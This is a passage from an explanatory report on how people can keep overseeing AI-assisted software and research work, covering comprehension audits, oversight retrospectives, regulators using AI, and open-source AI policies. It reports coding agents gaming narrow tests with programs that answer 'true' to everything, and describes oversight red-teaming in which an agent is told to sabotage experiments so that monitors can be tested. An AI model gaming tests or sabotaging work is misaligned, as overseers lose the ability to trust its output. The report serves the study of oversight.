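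Reporting laws might not have closed the gap. SB 53 requires companies to report critical incidents, which it defines mainly by death, injury or a clear increase in catastrophic risk, so a breach with minor effects may not qualify. A report filed by California's deadline would also have gone to officials in California, not Canberra. Soni notes that in September OpenAI began publishing regular reports of unexpected AI behaviour, starting with six cases. These should help outsiders, but OpenAI decides what to include, and a public report months after the event does little to help someone who has to secure a system.

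In Britain, by contrast, a government agency confirmed a discovery reported by AI companies. While testing unreleased models, Anthropic and OpenAI had each found mathematical weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. They told the US government first and have not published their methods. The Record's *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat* (2026) reports that Britain's National Cyber Security Centre confirmed in December, after a US briefing, that the discovery was new and valid and affected algorithms now in use. The agency saw no immediate threat.

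Here a public body judged very advanced AI-assisted work after being shown it. It helped that Britain has employed expert cryptographers for generations. The work may also have been easier to check than to do. Finding a weakness in an algorithm can take deep research, but a specialist can often check a described attack by following the mathematics or trying it on a smaller version of the algorithm. Nobody has said whether the agency's staff used AI, so this case is not clear evidence of what unassisted experts can do.

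The confirmation also depended on two companies choosing to disclose what they had found and on the US government choosing to share it. If they had kept quiet, Britain's cryptographers would have been as uninformed as Australia's officials were in July. The agency confirmed a claim about particular algorithms, which is a much narrower task than checking whether the unreleased models that found the weaknesses are safe to use.

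## Proposed remedies and the evidence for each

Officials who get access to a company's work still have to make sense of it, and the most direct way to help them is to give them AI too. *The Mills Review* (Mills, 2026) recommends this to the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), which regulates banks, insurers and other financial firms in the UK. Today firms assemble and submit evidence, which FCA staff read and follow up. Mills wants AI agents to sort these submissions, test them against what the FCA expects and draft requests for more information.

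### Giving overseers the same tools

The main argument for equal tools is that the overseer's capacity then grows with the producer's. *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* (2026) argues that overseers must monitor autonomous systems while they run, and that doing so in practice requires automation. No human staff could screen the billion agent decisions that Anthropic's software screened in August.

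Mills adds that a regulator with AI could notice harm that no single firm can see. Suppose 100 banks use the same AI model and each gets about 100 complaints a month. An update to the model makes complaints 5% more common. Each bank now gets about 105, which it can't distinguish from the usual variation of about ten either way. A regulator that sees all the complaints would find about 10,500 instead of 10,000, and chance would rarely move that total by more than 200. Once the data are in one place, simple arithmetic is enough to spot the rise, so AI would help mainly by sorting complaints that people wrote in their own words.

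Mills would let the FCA's AI agents recommend actions and prepare them for approval, but not act while staff only observe. Staff would formally make the decisions, but in the experiments on assisted judges, people often accepted a persuasive AI's mistakes. A supervisor who approves prepared actions all day may therefore not catch many mistakes.

If the FCA used the same model as the banks, it could also miss the same faults. It could choose a different model, but different models share some gaps, so staff would still need evidence from outside the AI, such as customers' complaints.

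The company being overseen may also control the tools used to oversee it. Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* (2026) reports that outside testers of new AI models often share one connection with a usage cap, and reach the cap before they can test thoroughly. An auditor who used an AI company's own model to audit that company would similarly depend on it for access, and would also have to trust that the model was impartial. The auditor could instead run a model with downloadable weights on their own computers. That model might be less capable, but the company couldn't limit or alter it.

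The cost of AI assistance depends on what overseers ask the AI to do. An AI review of a Django patch cost about 12 cents, while the software company StrongDM suggests spending at least $1,000 a day on AI for each engineer. At $1,000 a day each, a public body with twenty reviewers would spend about $4.4 million a year (assuming 220 working days), which few could afford.

Someone also has to check the AI that does the checking, but this doesn't require people to repeat every review. Chan and colleagues propose "oversight red-teaming", in which a company tells an AI agent to sabotage experiments in a test environment and counts how often its oversight system notices. If the system catches 30 of 40 attempts, its estimated miss rate is 25%. The true rate could be higher, because real sabotage or ordinary mistakes may be harder to spot than staged ones. Still, a regulator could plant errors to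 compare how well its staff catch them with and without AI before relying on either.

### Requiring people to understand their work

Better tools for overseers don't help much if the work's author can't answer their questions. Some software teams therefore require that somebody understand AI-written code before they use it. *Cognitive Debt in the GenAI Era* (2026) collects such advice from practitioners. One practitioner suggests that at least one person fully understand each change before it goes into use. Another describes an AI agent that quizzes developers about the code and blocks them from saving it until they can explain it. The quiz's weakness is that an AI judges the explanation, and it may be the same AI that wrote the code.

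Asking developers to rate their own understanding is easier but unreliable. In *The Comprehension Gap in LLM-Assisted Software Development* (2026), 33 developers rated how well they understood code they had written and code AI had generated. About half rated both the same. But in interviews afterwards, all 33 agreed that they generally understand generated code less well than their own, and nine said they usually understand it only weakly.

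AI companies offer learning modes that might help. One mode in Claude Code leaves small pieces of the program for the developer to write. But *Vibe Coding* (2026), a review of research on AI programming, notes that nobody has evaluated whether these modes close the gap in understanding.

### How a comprehension audit works

Bodkin and colleagues propose a much stricter test, the comprehension audit, for companies that build the most advanced AI models. Independent auditors would ask people to explain work they are responsible for. If they couldn't, the company would have to halt releases that depend on that work.

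Each audit covers one contribution, such as a finished experiment, a new dataset or a change to how a model is trained. A contribution may include hundreds of commits across many pull requests. Whoever directed the work and accepted its results is accountable for all of it, however much of it AI did.

The auditors spend months inside the company and need as much technical skill as the experts they question. They choose some contributions at random and others because of warning signs, such as a team's output tripling while its reviewers comment less. They study the code, the experiments and the record of decisions without telling the team. They may use AI to prepare, but must learn enough to question the experts from their own understanding.

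The team gets too little notice to learn work it doesn't already know. If the meeting doesn't take place in time, the contribution goes on hold. At the meeting, which might last up to ninety minutes, the auditors ask what the contribution does, why the team designed it that way and how it could fail. Participants may use AI to find and display files, but not to analyse them or produce answers. They also have to say if they learned something only after finishing the work.

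The audit requires three depths of understanding:

- The team must thoroughly understand the design, how the software behaves and the process that led to the result.
- It needs good familiarity with the main findings and how it analysed them.
- It does not have to explain why a neural network behaves as it does beyond what the field already knows.

For each important question, somebody on the team must have an adequate answer, but one person doesn't have to know everything. The team passes, passes with conditions or fails. A gap in a less important part leads to a conditional pass with a deadline for closing it.

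After a failure, the company must pause the release of every system that depends on the contribution, including internal releases. The pause lasts until the auditors confirm that the team has closed the gap or the team wins an appeal. If a unit keeps failing, it loses permission to release anything, and the company must withdraw affected releases.

Bodkin and colleagues illustrate the grades with two invented cases. In one, a team accurately describes a program that picks the best model from many training runs. An auditor asks what happens to a run that stops early, and the team's lead says the program leaves it out. A colleague opens the code and finds that the program replaces the missing scores with the median of the completed runs, so an unfinished run could win. Nobody knows whether an unfinished run ever has. The team fails, even though a reviewer had looked at every pull request and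 all the automatic tests had passed.

In the other case, an engineer discarded a strange test result without a good reason. Under questioning, the engineer explains what happened and admits that the decision can't be justified. The team passes because the audit grades understanding, not scientific judgement, so a team that passes may still have done its work badly.

### How many audits are enough

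Auditors can't question every team, but a fairly small random sample will reveal a widespread loss of understanding. Suppose a share p of all contributions would fail an audit. One contribution picked at random passes with probability 1 − p. If the results don't affect one another, n contributions all pass with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. The chance of finding at least one failure is therefore

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

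If a quarter of contributions would fail, 17 audits give a chance of 1 − 0.75¹⁷, or 99.2%. Sixteen audits would fall just short of 99%. Bodkin and colleagues give these numbers for other failure rates:

| Share that would fail | Audits for a 50% chance | Audits for a 90% chance | Audits for a 99% chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 14 | 45 | 90 |
| 10% | 7 | 22 | 44 |
| 25% | 3 | 9 | 17 |

The formula assumes that auditors recognise every failure. If they recognise only half, the chance that an audit finds one falls from 25% to 12.5%. The chance of finding at least one failure in 17 audits then drops from 99% to 90%, and 35 audits are needed to bring it back to 99%.

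Even if all 17 teams pass, the auditors can be 95% confident only that fewer than about 16% of contributions would fail. Seventeen audits are enough to detect a company that no longer understands much of its work, but they could easily miss one poorly understood project. Bodkin and colleagues propose that auditors use warning signs to look for such projects.

### Objections to comprehension audits

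People might cram for an audit or memorise an explanation that AI wrote for them. Short notice makes this harder, and so do follow-up questions, as with the unfinished training run. Auditors also look for records showing that somebody understood the work when the team approved it. A bright engineer could still learn a small contribution in a few days. The audit would then fail as a test of past understanding, but the company would at least end up with somebody who understands the work.

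Weak auditors are a more serious problem. Few people outside the leading AI companies know enough to question the companies' researchers, and organisations that employ such people depend on the companies for access and sometimes for income. Bodkin and colleagues propose a separate board to review the auditors' work, hear appeals and check whether auditors rely too much on AI. They also suggest mandatory outside audits in which the company can't choose its auditor, which would strongly protect against conflicts of interest. But making audits mandatory can't quickly create more qualified auditors.

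Competition gives companies a reason to weaken the audits, because a company that pauses a release may lose customers to one that doesn't. Anthropic and OpenAI have committed to hosting outside evaluators with access similar to an employee's, which would make audits possible, but neither has agreed to let evaluators test what its staff understand. A company that ran audits voluntarily could stop when they became inconvenient, so this problem is hard to solve without rules that bind all competitors.

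Nobody has tried a comprehension audit, which is the largest gap in the case for them. The closest evidence is a 1996 experiment by Mosier and colleagues, in which people who felt accountable for their decisions checked more and relied less on automation. Bodkin and colleagues propose a three-month pilot with two full-time auditors and 22 audits, enough for a 90% chance of finding at least one failure if one contribution in ten would fail. They estimate that the pilot would take about 1,000 hours of auditors' time and 150 hours of staff time, or roughly 45 and 7 hours per audit. It would not halt any releases.

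The pilot would test whether two auditors agree on their grades, with a target of 90%, and whether they can prepare in the time available. It would not show whether audits prevent faults. If the auditors found no gaps, that could mean staff understood their work or the auditors missed the gaps. To learn whether audits make the work safer, a company could audit randomly chosen teams and compare their later defects with those of other teams.

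### Learning from defects afterwards

Chan and colleagues propose oversight retrospectives, which would also compare defects. A company would take a random sample of its AI-generated work, including pull requests, data analyses and logs from monitoring training runs. For each item, it would record the kind of human review, how much AI helped with that review, and any defects found, including how serious they were and when they were discovered. The company could then see how many defects got past each kind of review and how long they went unnoticed.

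Comparing the defect rates of closely and lightly reviewed changes can easily mislead, because a company may give its riskiest changes to its most careful reviewers. Closely reviewed changes might then have more defects, say 6% compared with 3%, even if close review helps. The company could avoid this problem by choosing at random which changes of similar risk get close review.

Chan and colleagues expect these retrospectives to take the most effort of the methods they suggest for tracking how automation affects oversight. People and AI often write different parts of the same change, so the company needs a way to label which parts the AI wrote. Reviewers can usually agree on what counts as a bug, but they may disagree for years about whether a scientific analysis is flawed. A company's existing checks may also be better at finding human errors than AI errors.

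Bodkin and colleagues object that retrospectives reveal a problem only after it has happened and provide no rule for when a company must stop. Their audits would come earlier, but they rest on the untested assumption that poor understanding leads to worse work. A company that used both retrospectives and audits could test this by checking whether contributions that failed an audit later had more defects than those that passed.

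### Asking more of the person who submits

Other proposals make each submission easier to judge, without changing the overseer's tools or skills. *AI writes code faster. Your job is still to prove it works* (Osmani, 2026) suggests that every pull request should come with a short statement of its purpose, evidence that it works, its level of risk, the parts that AI wrote and one or two points that need a person's attention. AI can write most of this too, so the statement alone doesn't prove that the author understands the change. Evidence that a reviewer can run, such as a test or a reproducer, is more useful because it works no matter who wrote it. Formal proofs are the strongest evidence of this kind, but they apply only to the few claims that people can state precisely.

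Written specifications help reviewers check whether a program does what people wanted. In Zietsman's example, an executable specification for a function that splits a list into pages might state that, with ten items and five per page, the second page must contain items six to ten. One of his experiments showed by accident how much a stated rule can help. Comments in the test programs described the correct convention, and the AI reviewer just compared the code with them. Zietsman had to remove the comments to test what the reviewer could do without them.

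AI has made specifications faster to write. Zietsman cites a study at BMW in which AI turned descriptions of planned features into test scenarios in under five minutes, and staff said this often saved a full day per feature. People still have to check that the scenarios describe what users need. If the scenarios are wrong, the program will pass its tests by doing the wrong thing. Specifications also tend to miss faults that depend on timing, and code that works but gradually makes the whole program harder to change.

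Smaller changes are easier to review and to reject. The maintainers of the programming language OCaml turned down an AI-generated pull request of 13,000 lines. Osmani notes that the code wasn't necessarily bad, but nobody had time to review so much of it. If it had been split into 130 pieces, the maintainers could have stopped after the first few pieces if those were poor, even though the total number of lines would have been the same.

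Projects can also limit what they accept. *The Final Bottleneck* argues that once work arrives faster than people can process it, a bigger queue only hides the problem. The open-source project OpenClaw had more than 2,500 pull requests waiting. Another project, Pi, automatically closes pull requests from contributors who aren't yet trusted and sometimes stops accepting any pull requests for a while.

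*You can contribute if you* (Robles and German, 2026) examined the AI rules of 209 open-source projects. Forty-two ban AI contributions, and 34 of those say reviewing such contributions takes too much of the maintainers' time. Another 34 allow AI under conditions, and all of these require contributors to understand what they submit. Some projects, including NumPy and SciPy, accept code written with AI if the author discloses it, but don't accept AI-written bug reports. Maintainers can test the code, but a report of a nonexistent bug looks real until somebody has spent time trying to reproduce the bug.

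Disclosure is a common but weak requirement. *We Permit the Use of AI, but [...]* (2026) found that 48.8% of AI policies require it and 46.6% don't mention it. According to *AI Policy, Disclosure, and Human in the Loop* (2026), 74% of policies explicitly require human involvement, but many are vague, for example asking people to disclose "meaningful" use of AI. Even an honest disclosure shows a reviewer only that AI helped, not whether the author understood the result.

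These studies describe what the rules say but don't measure whether the rules reduce reviewers' work or the number of faults they miss. The best evidence that such rules reduce work comes from individual projects. For instance, curl stopped receiving fabricated reports after it ended its bug bounty, though better AI models may also have contributed.

### Who gets shut out

Limits on submissions affect newcomers most. Five of the projects that Robles and German studied exempt trusted contributors from their AI rules, and six accept only work on problems the maintainers have already agreed to address. A capable newcomer may therefore find it hard to make the first contribution that would earn trust. Maintainers also lose, because some of these newcomers would have become maintainers. The Zig programming language project bans AI contributions partly for this reason. It sees reviewing someone's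 first pull request as a way to develop a future colleague, and considers that time wasted if AI did the work.

Six projects, including Firefox, try to protect newcomers by reserving easy problems for them. LLVM, a widely used set of programming tools, bans AI on such problems so that people can learn from solving them.

Other rules exclude people for reasons unrelated to the quality of their work. Someone who writes poor English may need AI to describe a real bug. A user may have seen a program fail but not know how to reproduce the failure. A person with a valid legal claim may not be able to afford the lawyer whose signature a court requires. An open-source project can accept losing some good submissions, since a report that sits unread in a queue doesn't help anyone either. Courts and regulators are less free to turn people away, because people have a right to be heard even when their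 case is badly presented.

### Whether people still need to read the work

*Software Factories And The Agentic Moment* (McCarthy, 2026) describes a team that forbids people to write or review code. The team works at StrongDM, which makes software that controls access to companies' systems. Its approach goes much further than asking for better evidence. Willison (2026), who had seen a demonstration, compares it to a "dark factory", which needs no lights because nobody works inside.

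The team found that ordinary tests were not enough, because its coding agents sometimes passed a narrow test by writing a useless program that answered "true" to everything. The team now writes scenarios that describe what a user wants to do, and often stores them where the agents can't change them. It also built working copies of services such as Slack and Jira, so it can run thousands of scenarios an hour without disturbing the real ones. An AI helps judge what share of the runs would probably have satisfied the user.

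People on this team design the scenarios, so they still need to understand what the software is for, but they no longer try to understand how the code works. McCarthy argues that since late 2024 AI agents have tended to improve a long project as they work on it, whereas earlier agents accumulated errors until the project collapsed. He gives no figures for faults or security failures, so readers can't tell how well the method works.

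Stanford Law School's *Built by Agents, Tested by Agents, Trusted by Whom?* (2026) accepts that code that AI agents write and test may turn out better than human code. Its main concern is that when the code fails, nobody will know why or how to fix it. It also objects that the AI that judges the code may miss the same faults as the AI that wrote it. Customers who hear how a company tested its software have no standard for deciding whether the testing was enough. Contracts still disclaim liability in the same words that companies used when people read every line. A company that trusts its tests could offer a warranty based on them, but none had done so.

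Supporters can reply that AI will also find and fix the faults. Developers interviewed for *How Do Practitioners Build SE Agents?* (2026) already work this way. They put off understanding code that ran, asked AI to repair it when it broke, and relied on tests to confirm the repair. The study rates the effectiveness of this approach at only 53.9%. Such tests mostly confirm that old functions still work, and may miss a new fault that the repair introduces.

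Another argument for having people understand what machines produce is that machines can't be held responsible. *The Final Bottleneck* concludes that people must understand this output for as long as they are responsible for it. But it also notes that responsibility for bad cloth passed from the individual weaver to the factory, which replaced the cloth. A company can likewise pay for the damage its software causes even if none of its staff have read the code, so responsibility alone doesn't require understanding. Understanding matters more when replacement isn't enough, such as after a breach that exposes medical records, or when people must quickly work out what went wrong.

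Bodkin and colleagues would keep requiring human comprehension until somebody shows that automated review is adequate. That is a demanding standard. To be 95% confident that fewer than one approved change in 1,000 has a serious fault, a company would have to examine about 3,000 approved changes and find no serious faults. It would need a method that doesn't miss the same faults as the AI reviewer, and might have to repeat much of the work after switching to a new model.

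Human review has never had to meet that standard, and hurried reviewers often approve changes without comment. For ordinary software that a team can quickly repair, a fairer test seems to be whether automated review misses fewer serious faults than the human review it would replace. For advanced AI models or security software, a single missed fault could do much more harm, so the stricter standard makes more sense.

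Some companies already review code more closely when the stakes are higher. Osmani recommends that a person examine any code that handles payments, passwords or untrusted input. *Vibe Coding* describes a 90-day "code safety reset" at Amazon, which required two people to review each change to about 335 critical systems. This approach assigns scarce reviewers where mistakes would do the most harm. But it works only if the company knows which systems are critical, and a fault in a minor program can spread to a major one.
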